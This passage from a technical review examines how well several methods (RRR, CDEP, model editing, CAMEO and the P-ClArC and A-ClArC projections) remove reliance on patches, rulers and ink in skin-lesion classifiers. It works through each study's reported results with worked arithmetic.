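Raising the plain network's cutoff would have a similar effect without any retraining. The last column of the table estimates the share of cancers the plain network would catch if its cutoff were raised until it classified as many unpatched benign lesions correctly as the corrected network in that row. The estimate again assumes bell curves of equal width. CDEP and RRR fall below it, worst-case training matches it, and the combined method exceeds it by 2 points, well within the variation between runs. This rough estimate suggests that most of the apparent correction in the table is a shift in the cutoff.

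Heo and colleagues ranked the methods by accuracy in their worst group, a measure that improves under such a shift because the shift brings the groups closer together. The plain network scored 55.9 percent, RRR 60.2, CDEP 60.9 and the combined method 67.5. They write that CDEP failed to beat RRR, contrary to the 2020 result, but with standard deviations of 3.0 and 7.4 the two are tied.

Heo and colleagues give two possible reasons why CDEP did less well than in the original paper. First, Rieger and colleagues used different measures, AUC and F1. Second, they calculated the patch's contribution with a large pretrained network, whereas Heo and colleagues trained every method from scratch to keep the comparison fair. The second reason seems more important, because a network that already has useful features for color and texture can stop using the patch and use the lesion instead, while a small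 network trained from scratch has to learn those features from about 1,700 cancers.

Their more general objection to RRR is that the penalty makes the output insensitive to the patch pixels at their values in the training images, but does not constrain its sensitivity at values in between. In a toy problem with two features, one of them misleading, RRR produced a boundary that ignored the misleading feature near every training point but still curved along it elsewhere. Strong smoothing of the whole network straightened the boundary, but smoothing can also weaken the response to features that matter.

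Heo and colleagues also directly tested whether the networks relied on the patches, by filling the patches in benign images with an average color to resemble skin. For networks given worst-case training, accuracy on these images fell from 99.0 to 62.2 percent (± 17.0). With a related method, which bounds the output over a whole range of patch values instead of searching for the worst one, accuracy fell from 98.5 to 81.6 percent (± 16.5), or from 99.6 to 82.5 percent (± 9.5) when RRR was added. The filled areas may have confused the networks somewhat, but drops of 17 to 37 points would be unlikely if the networks ignored patches. The test did not include CDEP or the plain network for comparison.

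### Editing the network after training

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, correct a trained network without retraining it. They make a clean copy of a patched image by hand, covering the patch with skin from elsewhere in the picture. They then edit one layer of the network so that the patched image produces the same activations there as the clean copy.

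A layer multiplies its input *k* by a weight matrix *W* to produce an output *v*. Let *k*\* be the input from the patched image and *v*\* the output from the clean copy. The edited weights are

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*\*)ᵀ

where the vector Λ is chosen to bring *W*′*k*\* as close as possible to *v*\*. The matrix *C* summarizes the inputs that the layer usually receives. Its inverse directs the change toward whatever is unusual about *k*\*, so that other images are affected as little as possible.

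The program uses attribution to choose which layer to edit. It compares the patched image with its clean copy, calculates how much each layer's activations contribute to the difference in output, and weights that contribution by the direction in which an edit could act. It edits the highest-scoring layer, then repeats the process. For ISIC, Yang and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 5 percent in overall performance and aimed for a gap of at most 1 percent between patched and clean images.

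The test used EfficientNet-B4, a newer and much smaller network than VGG16, on images of benign and malignant lesions. The static edit changes only the last layer, while the dynamic edit changes a layer chosen by attribution. A-ClArC, an earlier method, retrains a network with the artifact's signal added to its activations.

| Method | Hand-cleaned images | Overall accuracy | Without patch | With patch | Gap |
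|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | – | 79.0 | 61.5 | 87.5 | 26.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10 | 79.5 | 62.0 | 83.0 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 20 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 64.5 | 11.5 |
| A-ClArC | 20 | 79.5 | 54.5 | 59.5 | 5.0 |
| Static edit | 10 | 79.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 4.5 |
| Dynamic edit | 10 | 80.0 | 61.0 | 62.5 | 1.5 |

With only ten cleaned images, the dynamic edit nearly closed the gap, but it did so by lowering accuracy on patched images by 25 points. Accuracy on images without patches, which is what matters in a clinic that uses none, went from 61.5 to 61.0 percent. Every score is a multiple of 0.5, which would fit test sets of 200 images. If so, the difference between the two edits' gaps amounts to about six images.

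A gap of zero may also be the wrong target for these images. It makes sense when researchers paste a logo onto randomly chosen pictures, as Yang and colleagues did in other experiments, because the pictures with and without the logo are then equally hard to classify. But in Rieger and colleagues' data, even a network trained without patched images did much better on the patched lesions than on the others. A network that ignored the patch should therefore do better on them too, and an accuracy of 62.5 percent could mean that the edit damaged something besides the response to the patch.

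The effect on cancer detection is again unknown, since Yang and colleagues give no separate accuracy for malignant lesions. The columns with and without patches appear to cover only benign lesions, as in their other experiments. If so, the overall test set must have a much larger share of malignant images than the data of Rieger and colleagues, where 89 percent of the images are benign. With that mix and about 62 percent of benign images classified correctly, overall accuracy could not exceed 66 percent even if the network caught every cancer, yet it stays near 80 percent. This stable accuracy is compatible with a rise in sensitivity or with very few patched images in the overall set.

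### Blanking the corner where rulers sit

Attribution can also guide changes to the training images. *CAMEO* (Attia and Mukherjee, 2026) uses heatmaps to find the lesion, repaints the skin around it in a range of synthetic skin tones, and retrains the network on the originals and the repainted copies. Rulers interfere with finding the lesion because their sharp edges attract high attribution. In HAM10000 they often lie in the upper right, so *CAMEO* sets all attribution to zero in the top 30 percent and right-hand 40 percent of each heatmap.

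This blanking only keeps the ruler out of the estimated lesion so that the repainting can cover it. Unlike RRR and CDEP, it does not penalize the network for using the ruler. It misses rulers outside the corner and removes part of the outline of any lesion that extends into the corner. The outlines were fairly inaccurate anyway. Their average overlap with dermatologists' outlines (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.42, compared with 0.55 for a simple brightness threshold.

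The heatmaps were often unreliable. Attia and Mukherjee added imperceptible noise to 3,000 training images, and the heatmap changed substantially for a quarter of them. In about half of the images, more than 40 percent of the attribution lay near the border. Attia and Mukherjee kept the unstable images but made two repainted copies of each instead of one, using a wider range of skin tones. RRR and CDEP also depend on attributions but have no comparable check.

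The network, an EfficientNet-B4, was trained on 774 melanomas and 774 other lesions and tested on 171 of each. With the correction, accuracy was 83.6 percent and the AUC was 0.913. Without it, they were 84.8 percent and 0.912. The macro F1 equals the accuracy to three decimals in both cases, which on a balanced test set is possible only if sensitivity and specificity are close. Melanoma sensitivity must therefore be between about 77 and 90 percent with the correction and between about 79 and 90 percent without it, so the correction is unlikely to have reduced it by much.

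When Attia and Mukherjee replaced the backgrounds of the test images, accuracy fell by 8.2 points without the correction and by 2.1 with it, averaged over five training runs. The new backgrounds removed rulers, dark corners and the original skin together, so the test doesn't show which of them accounts for the improvement. Training with random backgrounds gave 81.6 percent accuracy on the altered images, about the same as the 81.0 percent with realistic skin tones.

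The gain did not carry over to an external set of 100 ISIC images of darker skin, half of them melanomas. Accuracy there was 66 percent with the correction and 64 percent without it, a difference of two images. A third network, trained without any correction on all 6,998 available images instead of the balanced set of 1,548, reached 82 percent. Attia and Mukherjee suggest that the larger training set covered a wider range of images.

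## Projecting the colored-patch direction out of a network

Penalties such as RRR and CDEP need a mask of the patch in every affected image. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020), Anders, Weber and colleagues proposed a correction that needs only a list of the affected images, and a way to compile that list. They use the list to estimate how a patch shifts the activations, the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. They then either cancel the shift in the trained network or retrain the later layers to ignore it.

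### Finding patched images from their heatmaps

The search method, spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), looks for groups of images that a network classifies for similar reasons. It needs an attribution map for every image of one diagnosis. Anders and colleagues make these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score for the diagnosis among the neurons of the previous layer, roughly in proportion to what each contributed. LRP repeats this backward, layer by layer, until the score is spread over the pixels.

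In most nevus images, the attribution should lie on the mole. If the network also relies on patches, the maps of patched nevi will have much of it off to the side. SpRAy compares the maps in pairs and links each one to those most similar to it. Let *A* be the matrix of links and *D* the diagonal matrix that holds each image's total. The program then computes the normalized graph Laplacian:

*L* = *I* − *D*^(−1/2) *A* *D*^(−1/2)

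If the images formed two groups with no links between them, exactly two eigenvalues of *L* would be zero, and their eigenvectors would show which image belongs to which group. A few stray links raise the second eigenvalue slightly above zero, but its eigenvector still separates the groups. The program therefore clusters the images by their entries in the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. A person then checks whether the images in any cluster share an artifact.

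Clustering the activations themselves may miss this kind of artifact, though it is simpler. Anders and colleagues put a small gray square on a quarter of the airplane pictures in a photo collection, then searched for pictures with outlying activations, but did no better than chance (AUC about 0.50). Every picture with the square still showed a real airplane, so the network responded to it as an airplane, just as a lesion classifier would respond to a patched nevus as a nevus.

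SpRAy can also miss artifacts. For each of the ten handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues colored 20 percent of that digit's images and trained a network. The colored images separated clearly for six digits. They did not separate for the digit 8, although the network trained with colored 8s often mistook other colored digits for an 8. Distinct clusters are not always artifacts, either. Among photographs of swimming trunks, the two most distinct clusters were ordinary pictures of trunks, and only the third showed the network relying on bare upper bodies.

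Patches are also hard to find by comparing heatmaps, because they can lie on any side of the mole and two patched images may have quite different heatmaps. Anders and colleagues also cluster attributions from the network's internal layers, which depend less on position. Their skin experiment tests the correction more than the search for artifacts, since they describe the patches in ISIC 2019 as a known problem.

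### From a list of images to a direction

A layer's activations for one image can be treated as a point *a* in a space with one axis per neuron. Nevi with and without patches form two clouds in this space. Anders and colleagues train a linear classifier, a support vector machine, to separate the clouds with a flat boundary. They scale its weight vector, which is perpendicular to the boundary, to length 1 and use it as the artifact direction *v*.

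Both clouds should come from lesions with the same diagnosis. If the patch-free cloud also contained melanomas, *v* would point partly from melanoma toward nevus, and projecting it out would remove diagnostic evidence.

A direction estimated from one class may not fit the others. Anders and colleagues found this in a network that classified faces as male or female and used shirt collars as a sign of a man. They estimated the collar direction from pictures of men. Removing it did not reliably reduce the influence of collars in pictures of women, and in one case it suppressed a pearl necklace. The same problem could be serious for skin lesions, because ISIC 2019 has no labeled patches beside melanomas from which to estimate or check the direction.

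### The projection

Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) replaces the activations *a* with

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*)

where *z* is the mean activation of artifact-free images. The product *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) is a single number, which measures how far the image lies from that mean along *v*. The formula subtracts this distance and leaves everything perpendicular to *v* unchanged. The program inserts this step after the chosen layer and applies it to every image, with or without a patch. It needs no retraining.

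Take a layer with two neurons, *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *z* = (1, 2). An image with a patch has activations (4, 5).

- Its difference from the mean is (4, 5) − (1, 2) = (3, 3).
- Along *v*, that is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2.
- The correction subtracts 4.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.52, 3.36).
- The image moves to (1.48, 1.64).

A melanoma without a patch has activations (3, 2). It differs from the mean by (2, 0), which has a component of 1.2 along *v*. The correction subtracts this component, (0.72, 0.96), and moves the activations to (2.28, 1.04). Suppose the network flags a lesion as melanoma when the first neuron's activation exceeds 2.5. The network would flag this melanoma before the correction and miss it afterwards, even though the image has no patch.

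### The two assumptions behind it

P-ClArC leaves patch-free images nearly unchanged only under two assumptions. The first, which Anders and colleagues call strong, is that all other features lie in directions perpendicular to *v*. The second follows from the first and is that patch-free images all have about the same component along *v*. Then *v*ᵀ*a* ≈ *v*ᵀ*z*, and the formula subtracts almost nothing.

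The melanoma in the example meets neither condition. Its evidence lies along (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with *v*; perpendicular directions would have a cosine of 0. Its component along *v* is 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the average patch-free image. When the cosine is *c*, projection removes a fraction *c*² of the evidence's distance from the mean. Here the first neuron's activation falls from 2 above the mean to 1.28 above it, a loss of 36 percent.

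An example with two neurons exaggerates the danger, because unrelated directions in a layer with hundreds of neurons are usually almost perpendicular. But the features a network learns may be related. Bareeva and colleagues estimated the direction for bright reflections in a network trained on ISIC 2019 and examined 500 randomly chosen images without reflections. These images varied considerably along the direction, and those with pale skin or white patches of skin scored especially high. Such areas may matter for the diagnosis. When they projected out the directions for reflections, colored patches and ink together, accuracy on the ordinary test images fell from 83.3 to 61.0 percent.

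### Adding the direction during training

The training-time counterpart, augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC), gives the patch signal to images of every diagnosis, so that it no longer says anything about which diagnosis is right. The formula is the same, except that the mean now comes from images with the artifact:

*h*(*a*) = *a* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*⁺)

If the patched images in the example average *z*⁺ = (4, 6), their component along *v* is 7.2. The melanoma at (3, 2) has a component of 3.4, so the program adds 3.8 × (0.6, 0.8) and moves it to (5.28, 5.04). The label remains melanoma. A network that treats a high value along *v* as a sign of a nevus now makes an error on this image, and training reduces its reliance on *v*. The layers up to the chosen one stay frozen because *v* would stop representing the patch as their weights changed.

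*From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) describes A-ClArC as adding the artifact to the activations of all images. In their experiments on everyday photographs, Anders and colleagues instead altered each image with a probability of 50 percent and mixed in the direction at half strength, so training still included ordinary activations.

A-ClArC takes longer than P-ClArC, but if some melanoma evidence lies along *v*, the later layers can learn to rely more on evidence from other directions. P-ClArC removes the same evidence but keeps the weights that the network learned when the evidence was available.

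### Why a classifier's weights can point the wrong way

Both corrections depend on *v* matching the shift that a patch causes. The weights of a linear classifier may not match this shift, because the classifier only has to separate patched from patch-free images. It can do this better by also using neurons that don't respond to patches.

Suppose one neuron responds to patches and to strong color anywhere in the picture, while a second responds only to strong color. Without patches, both vary with a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. A patch raises the first neuron by 1, so the true direction is *d* = (1, 0). For two bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the weights that separate them best are

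*w* = Σ⁻¹*d*

which is proportional to (1, −0.8). The negative weight is useful for detection, because subtracting the second neuron removes color that has nothing to do with a patch. But *w* is now 39 degrees away from the true direction. Projecting it out would turn the patch's shift of (1, 0) into (0.39, 0.49). About 62 percent of the shift's length would remain, and part of it would now affect a neuron to which the patch originally made no difference.

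Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, use the covariance between the activations and the patch label instead. They call the result a pattern, and Dreyer and colleagues call it a signal direction:

*v* ∝ Σₓ (*a*(*x*) − *ā*)(*t*(*x*) − *t̄*)

The sum runs over all images *x*. The label *t* is 1 for images with a patch and 0 for the others, and the bars mark averages. If a share *p* of the images has a patch, dividing the sum by the number of images gives *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the two groups' mean activations. The direction is therefore the mean activation of the patched images minus that of the others. In the example with two neurons, it is exactly (1, 0).

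This difference in means also scales correctly with each neuron's activations. If one neuron's activations are a thousand times larger, a patch's effect on that neuron is a thousand times larger too, and so is the difference in means. A classifier instead gives that neuron a smaller weight. Rescaling the activations beforehand reduces this problem, but in tests by Pahde and colleagues, the difference in means was still closer to the true direction than the classifier's weights.

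### How closely the directions match

Researchers test the estimated direction by inserting an artifact into an image, recording how the activations change, and computing the cosine between that change and the direction. A cosine of 1 means the two match perfectly.

| Test | Correlation-based direction | Classifier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three inserted artifacts, VGG-16 (Dreyer and colleagues) | above 0.90 | below 0.60 |
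| Reflection, ResNet-18, estimated from images with and without an inserted reflection (Bareeva and colleagues) | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Reflection, ResNet-18, estimated from images in the dataset (Bareeva and colleagues) | 0.469 | 0.328 |

The rows are not directly comparable. Dreyer and colleagues compared each direction with the average change over all images, whereas Bareeva and colleagues averaged the cosines for individual images, which is a harder test because the change varies somewhat from image to image. Only one of the three artifacts in the first row was in skin images, and it was a barely visible message hidden in the least significant bits of the pixel values. Pahde and colleagues inserted a timestamp into 1 percent of the melanoma images in ISIC 2019 and found that the pattern was closer to the true direction than the classifier weights were at all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16.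 The classifier weights were better at identifying which images had the timestamp, so they remain a good choice for detecting an artifact.

Projecting out a direction that closely matches the shift caused by the patch still leaves much of that shift in place. If *c* is the cosine between the direction and the shift, a share √(1 − *c*²) of the shift's length remains, which is 44 percent at a cosine of 0.90 and 80 percent at 0.60. The harm from this remainder depends on whether the later layers respond to it.

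The match may be worse for real patches than for inserted artifacts, because the difference in means captures everything that sets the patched images apart, possibly including the patients' age and the camera. The table partly supports this concern, since the reflection direction was less accurate when Bareeva and colleagues estimated it from naturally occurring reflections.

Pahde and colleagues also tested the directions on the real patches in ISIC 2019, using them in a fine-tuning penalty instead of a projection. The pattern did much better than the support vector machine's weights in one of the three networks, VGG-16. There, the share of attribution on the patch fell from 51 percent to 46 with the weights and to 31 with the pattern, while accuracy on clean images fell from 83 percent to 82 with either direction. In ResNet-18, the share stayed at 26 percent with both directions. In EfficientNet-B0,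 the pattern lowered the share only from 37 percent to 34, and accuracy on clean images dropped from 87 percent to 84.

### The ISIC 2019 test, layer by layer

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on ISIC 2019 before these refinements, using directions found by a support vector machine. They trained a VGG-16, already pretrained on everyday photographs, on the skin images for 100 epochs and held out 10 percent of the images for testing. The network diagnosed 82.15 percent of the held-out images correctly.

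To simulate a patch, they added the patch direction to the activations of every image at one layer, then applied the projection. The table gives the mean probabilities the network assigned to the true diagnosis and to nevus. Layer 0 is the input image, and higher numbers are closer to the output.

| | True diagnosis, layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Nevus, layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
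| Unaltered | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Direction added | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Direction added, then projection | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

At layer 10, adding the direction made the network classify almost everything as a nevus, and projecting it out restored the original probabilities almost completely. At layer 0, adding the direction lowered the nevus probability to zero. A patch should raise that probability, so the direction evidently did not represent a patch at that layer.

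The two sets of averages can't both give every image the same weight. Nevi make up 51 percent of the dataset, so even if every other image had a nevus probability of 1, the nevi would have to contribute 0.45 to reach a mean of 0.94. Nevus is their true diagnosis, so the mean probability of the true diagnosis would also be at least 0.45. The reported values of 0.11 and 0.30 must therefore exclude the nevi or give them less weight. The collapse is still clear, because a mean of 0.94 also implies that images with other diagnoses had an average nevus probability of at least 0.88.

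Heatmaps for three patched nevi suggest that the layer 10 direction represented the patch. The parts of the image that activated it closely matched the patches, and after the projection the network relied less on the patches and more on the moles. At layer 4, the activation was more diffuse and partly covered a mole, and the projection sometimes reduced attribution on the mole as well. Three images are a small sample, but they are better evidence about real patches than the restored probabilities.

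### The poison and the correction are the same vector

The recovery in the table follows almost entirely from algebra. Let the poison add any amount *s* of the direction *v*. Because *v* has length 1, *v*ᵀ*v* = 1, and

*h*(*a* + *s v*) = *a* + *s v* − *v* *v*ᵀ(*a* − *z*) − *s v* = *h*(*a*)

The projection cancels the poison exactly, however strong it is, even if *v* represents hair or nothing at all. At layer 0, where the direction was meaningless, the projection still brought the true-diagnosis probability back from 0.38 to 0.83. Anders and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also check that adding the direction raises the nevus probability. But that check only shows that *v* represents something typical of nevi, which could be a feature of the moles themselves.

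If the poison moves the activations only along *v*, the last row of the table also shows how the projection affects unaltered images. In that case, projecting out the layer 10 direction hardly changed the network's confidence on those images. The experiment doesn't show that the network would correctly classify a melanoma with a real patch beside it.

The added vector may also have been much stronger than any real patch. When Pahde and colleagues pasted patches into every test image, accuracy fell only from 84 to 79 percent in ResNet-18 and from 87 to 82 percent in EfficientNet-B0. VGG-16 may be more sensitive to patches, but adding the vector lowered the true-diagnosis probability from 0.97 to 0.11, a much larger drop.

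Inserting an artifact into the pixels is a fairer test, because the shift it causes need not lie along *v*. Dreyer and colleagues did this with their hidden message, using the more accurate correlation-based direction. VGG-16's accuracy on ISIC 2019 fell from 76.2 percent on clean images to 34.9 percent with the message in every image. P-ClArC raised it to 49.0 percent and A-ClArC to 49.5, so each recovered only about a third of the loss. The share recovered could differ for patches, which affect only part of the image while the message affects all of it, but near-complete recovery can't be assumed.

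### Training images and missed melanomas

Anders and colleagues calculated the probabilities on the training images, explaining that the official ISIC 2019 test set had no published labels. They could have used the 10 percent they had held out. The network gave the true diagnosis a mean probability of 0.97 on the training images but misdiagnoses 18 percent of new images, so it had fitted its training images very closely. Most of them lie far from any decision boundary, so a projection could shift them noticeably without changing the diagnosis. The same shift could change more diagnoses among new images, which lie closer to the boundaries on average.

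The reported results also don't include sensitivity for melanoma. The mean probability of the true diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.96, but because melanomas are only 18 percent of the images, their drop could be several times as large. That would still be small on the training set. On new images, the effect on melanomas could range from negligible to serious. Patches appear with nevi, so if the patch direction also contains some real evidence of a nevus, removing it would affect how well the network distinguishes nevi from melanomas.

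Anders and colleagues warn that P-ClArC will not improve how well a network generalizes, because it leaves the weights unchanged and so the network cannot learn other features. They see its main strength as giving a fairer estimate of generalization, with the artifact's contribution removed. A hospital could use it to check a classifier before buying it, but a classifier that had learned too little about lesions would still need retraining.

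## Correcting skin marker, patch and ruler one after another

A network trained on ISIC 2019 can rely on patches, rulers and ink, so correcting it for one may leave it relying on the others, as happened with rulers in Rieger and colleagues' experiment. In *Reveal to Revise*, Frederik Pahde, Maximilian Dreyer and two co-authors corrected one network for all three artifacts in turn. They also compared RRR, CDEP, P-ClArC and A-ClArC on the same patched images.

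Their procedure has four steps: find an artifact, locate it in the images, correct the network, and test it on images with the artifact pasted in. If a new search reveals another artifact, the cycle starts again.

### Finding an artifact

One way to find artifacts is SpRAy, which the Berlin group applied to attributions from the network's internal layers. The other is concept relevance propagation (CRP), which examines individual neurons. It ranks the images by how much a neuron contributed to the prediction and darkens the parts of each image irrelevant to that contribution. If the top-ranked images for a neuron show only stickers, the neuron probably responds to stickers, and a person can use those images as the list of patched examples.

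CRP can find artifacts that SpRAy misses. The group also trained networks to estimate children's ages from X-rays of the hand. Radiologists place a lead letter "L" beside the hand, and because all hands in the dataset are scaled to a similar size, the letter looks larger beside a small child's hand. CRP showed that the networks were using the letter, but SpRAy produced no cluster for it.

### Locating it from its direction

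RRR and CDEP need masks. The Berlin group made them using the artifact direction *v*, here the weights of a linear classifier, while Rieger and colleagues used a color filter.

An ordinary attribution map starts from the score for a diagnosis, so it mixes the influence of the lesion with that of the artifact. This map starts from the product of each neuron's activation and its entry in *v*:

*R* = *a* ∘ *v*

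If three neurons have activations (2, 0, 5) and the direction is (0.8, 0.6, 0), the starting values are the elementwise products (1.6, 0, 0). The third neuron is the most active, but its weight in the direction is zero, so it contributes nothing to the map. LRP then distributes the 1.6 backward over the pixels. The resulting map explains the linear classifier's output, which is the sum of these products, and a threshold turns the map into a mask.

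The best layer differs between artifacts. In the group's VGG-16 examples, the directions come from the fourth of 13 convolutional layers for patches, the sixth for skin marker and the last for rulers. Early layers respond to simple features such as color, which may be enough to locate a patch, but recognizing a ruler probably requires combining many edges.

The masks mark the pixels that RRR and CDEP penalize, define the region for measuring artifact relevance, and are used to cut out the artifacts that the researchers paste into test images. Using the same masks for all three steps saves a great deal of hand labeling, but any error in them affects all three. If the masks miss the faint end of a ruler, the penalty doesn't cover it, the relevance measure doesn't count it, and the test images don't contain it.

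### The patch comparison

The group trained on 80 percent of ISIC 2019, chose settings on 10 percent and tested on the remaining 10 percent (about 2,530 images). For each correction that involved training, they fine-tuned only the last, fully connected layers for ten epochs. Their version of RRR penalizes the overlap between the gradient and the mask, regardless of the gradient's overall size. They could not apply CDEP to EfficientNet-B0 because existing implementations were incompatible. All values are percentages.

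| Network | Correction | Artifact relevance | Accuracy, patch pasted in | Accuracy, original images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 45.5 | 71.5 | 80.1 |
| | RRR | 14.3 | 74.4 | 78.0 |
| | CDEP | 23.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| | P-ClArC | 41.9 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| | A-ClArC | 42.8 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| ResNet-18 | None | 33.1 | 76.8 | 83.3 |
| | RRR | 30.3 | 77.1 | 83.4 |
| | CDEP | 25.4 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
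| | P-ClArC | 32.0 | 75.9 | 82.5 |
| | A-ClArC | 32.9 | 76.2 | 81.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 45.6 | 80.1 | 85.4 |
| | RRR | 34.5 | 80.1 | 84.6 |
| | P-ClArC | 41.3 | 80.4 | 85.5 |
| | A-ClArC | 45.7 | 80.1 | 84.9 |

In VGG-16, RRR removed about two-thirds of the relevance on the patch but recovered only 2.9 of the 8.6 points of accuracy lost when the patch was pasted in. It also lowered accuracy on the original images by 2.1 points. At those rates, RRR would increase a clinic's correct diagnoses only if more than 42 percent of its images contained a patch (2.1 / (2.1 + 2.9)). P-ClArC and CDEP did not lower accuracy on the original images, but they gained only 1.5 and 0.8 points on images with the patch.

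The gains were even smaller in the other two networks. The best correction added 0.7 points with the patch in ResNet-18 and 0.3 in EfficientNet-B0, or about 18 and 8 test images. The table doesn't report how much results varied between training runs, so gains of this size could be due to chance.

However, accuracy may understate the harm that patches do, because about half of the test images are nevi, and for those a patch points toward the right diagnosis. If pasting in the patch left accuracy on nevi unchanged, VGG-16's overall loss of 8.6 points came entirely from the other diagnoses, where accuracy must have fallen by about 18 points on average. The F1 scores give this reading some support. With the patch pasted in, RRR raised VGG-16's F1 by 4.5 points, from 59.7 to 64.2, which is more than it raised accuracy. If F1 is averaged over the classes, the larger gain would fit an improvement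 in the rarer diagnoses.

### Why relevance and accuracy can disagree

In the table, a drop in relevance does not reliably come with a gain in accuracy. In VGG-16, P-ClArC hardly changed relevance but raised accuracy with the patch more than CDEP did, even though CDEP nearly halved relevance. In EfficientNet-B0, RRR lowered relevance by 11 points but did not change accuracy with the patch.

The disagreement is larger for an artificial artifact that the group tested in the same way. They inserted the words "Clever Hans" into 10 percent of the melanoma training images and later into every test image. A-ClArC raised EfficientNet-B0's accuracy on those test images from 30.2 to 79.4 percent, although relevance on the text rose slightly, from 63.9 to 65.6 percent. RRR reduced relevance on the text in VGG-16 from 76.3 to 12.0 percent but raised accuracy only from 19.1 to 32.4 percent. The group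 suspects that the signal in VGG-16 was so strong that fine-tuning only the last layer could not teach the network another way to diagnose.

The disagreement arises partly because relevance measures a share of one diagnosis's score, while the predicted diagnosis depends on the differences between scores. If a network gives a lesion a nevus score of 5 and a melanoma score of 4, and the patch contributes 2 to each, the patch accounts for 40 percent of the nevus score. But removing its contribution would leave scores of 3 and 2, with the same difference and the same probabilities.

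A correction can also lower the patch's relevance without changing its effect on the diagnosis. Suppose the patch contributes 2 to a nevus score of 4 and nothing to a melanoma score of 3. Its relevance is 50 percent, and without it the network would diagnose melanoma. If a correction raises the nevus score to 10 and the melanoma score to 9 but leaves the patch's contribution at 2, relevance falls to 20 percent, yet the network would still diagnose melanoma without the patch.

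The measure also favors RRR and CDEP, since their penalties target attribution directly. Low relevance after RRR shows that the penalty worked as designed, but determining whether the network now makes better use of the lesion requires checking its diagnoses.

### Ink, then patches, then rulers

To correct the artifacts one after another, the group used RRR on the same VGG-16. They first penalized attention to ink, then added a penalty for patches and finally one for rulers. They kept the earlier penalties in the loss so that the network would not relearn an artifact it had stopped using. Table cells with three values list ink, patch and ruler in that order.

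| Corrected so far | Artifact relevance (%) | Accuracy with artifact pasted in (%) | Accuracy, original images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.4 / 45.5 / 24.2 | 71.8 / 71.5 / 68.7 | 80.1 |
| Ink | 13.1 / 35.0 / 21.3 | 72.2 / 72.6 / 68.4 | 80.0 |
| Ink, patch | 12.8 / 16.8 / 16.8 | 72.3 / 74.6 / 68.6 | 79.7 |
| Ink, patch, ruler | 14.6 / 15.7 / 8.5 | 72.4 / 74.5 / 71.8 | 79.9 |

The corrections largely did not undo one another. Relevance on ink rose by 1.8 points in the last step, but accuracy on images with ink did not fall. Some corrections also had overlapping effects. Penalizing ink lowered relevance on patches by 10.5 points, twice as much as on the ink itself. The group attributes this to features in the network that respond to both, which seems plausible because both are strongly colored.

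Rulers were less affected by the corrections for other artifacts. Accuracy with a pasted ruler stayed near 68.5 percent through the first two steps and rose by about 3 points only when the penalty covered rulers. Correcting two artifacts did almost nothing for the third, which is a practical reason to search for each one in turn.

Over the whole sequence of corrections, accuracy on images with the artifact pasted in rose by 0.6 points for ink (about 15 images), 3.0 for patches and 3.1 for rulers (nearly 80 images each). Most of the accuracy lost to each artifact was still missing, as the gap from the original images shrank from 8.3 to 7.5 points for ink, from 8.6 to 5.4 for patches and from 11.4 to 8.1 for rulers.

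Correcting the three artifacts in sequence lowered performance on the original images by 0.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for RRR in the patch comparison, while the gain on images with patches was about the same. The published settings cover only the corrections of single artifacts, so it is unclear whether the smaller drop is due to a weaker penalty, the longer fine-tuning or chance.

### What a pasted artifact covers

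Some of the remaining loss may not come from shortcuts. A ruler or sticker pasted into a new image can cover part of the lesion, and the Berlin group warns that this limits comparisons between pasted and original images. If a sticker hides the irregular border of a melanoma, a network that ignores stickers may still get the diagnosis wrong. Even a perfect correction would therefore stay below 80 percent accuracy, but nobody knows how far below.

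The published tables include no control that separates the two effects. Researchers could add one by pasting a piece of plain skin, with the same shape and position as the artifact, into another copy of each test image. The drop in accuracy with plain skin would estimate the effect of covering the lesion, and any further drop with the real artifact would measure the effect of the shortcut.

Comparing two versions of a network on the same pasted images reduces the effect of covering, because the pasted artifacts cover the same pixels for both versions. The gains of about 3 points for patches and rulers are therefore better evidence than the remaining differences of 5 to 8 points.

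### How many melanomas the network missed

All of these accuracies average over eight diagnoses, so melanoma sensitivity could change without much effect on them. The drop from 80.1 to 79.9 percent means about 5 more errors among the 2,530 test images. The network could have missed 45 more melanomas, a loss of 10 points in sensitivity, while diagnosing 40 more nevi or keratoses correctly. The results don't suggest that this happened, but they don't rule it out. The nearly constant F1, 73.9 before the sequence and 74.0 after it, makes it less likely, although melanoma counts for only one-eighth of the F1 if it is averaged over the classes.

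Accuracy also treats all errors alike. A melanoma mistaken for a squamous cell carcinoma would probably still be biopsied, but a patient whose melanoma is mistaken for a nevus could be sent home. Patches push predictions toward nevus, so the second error is the main concern. The appendix of *Reveal to Revise* lists the eight classes but gives no per-class results. The code is public, so another group could retrain the networks and compute melanoma sensitivity with each artifact pasted into the images.

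### Finding more artifacts: the 2025 extension

In 2025, Pahde and colleagues extended the procedure with ways to complete the artifact lists. A person starts with a few images from a cluster, computes the artifact direction, and ranks the unlabeled images by their component along it. The person then checks the highest-ranked images, adds any that show the artifact to the list, and recomputes the direction, repeating these steps until no new ones are found.

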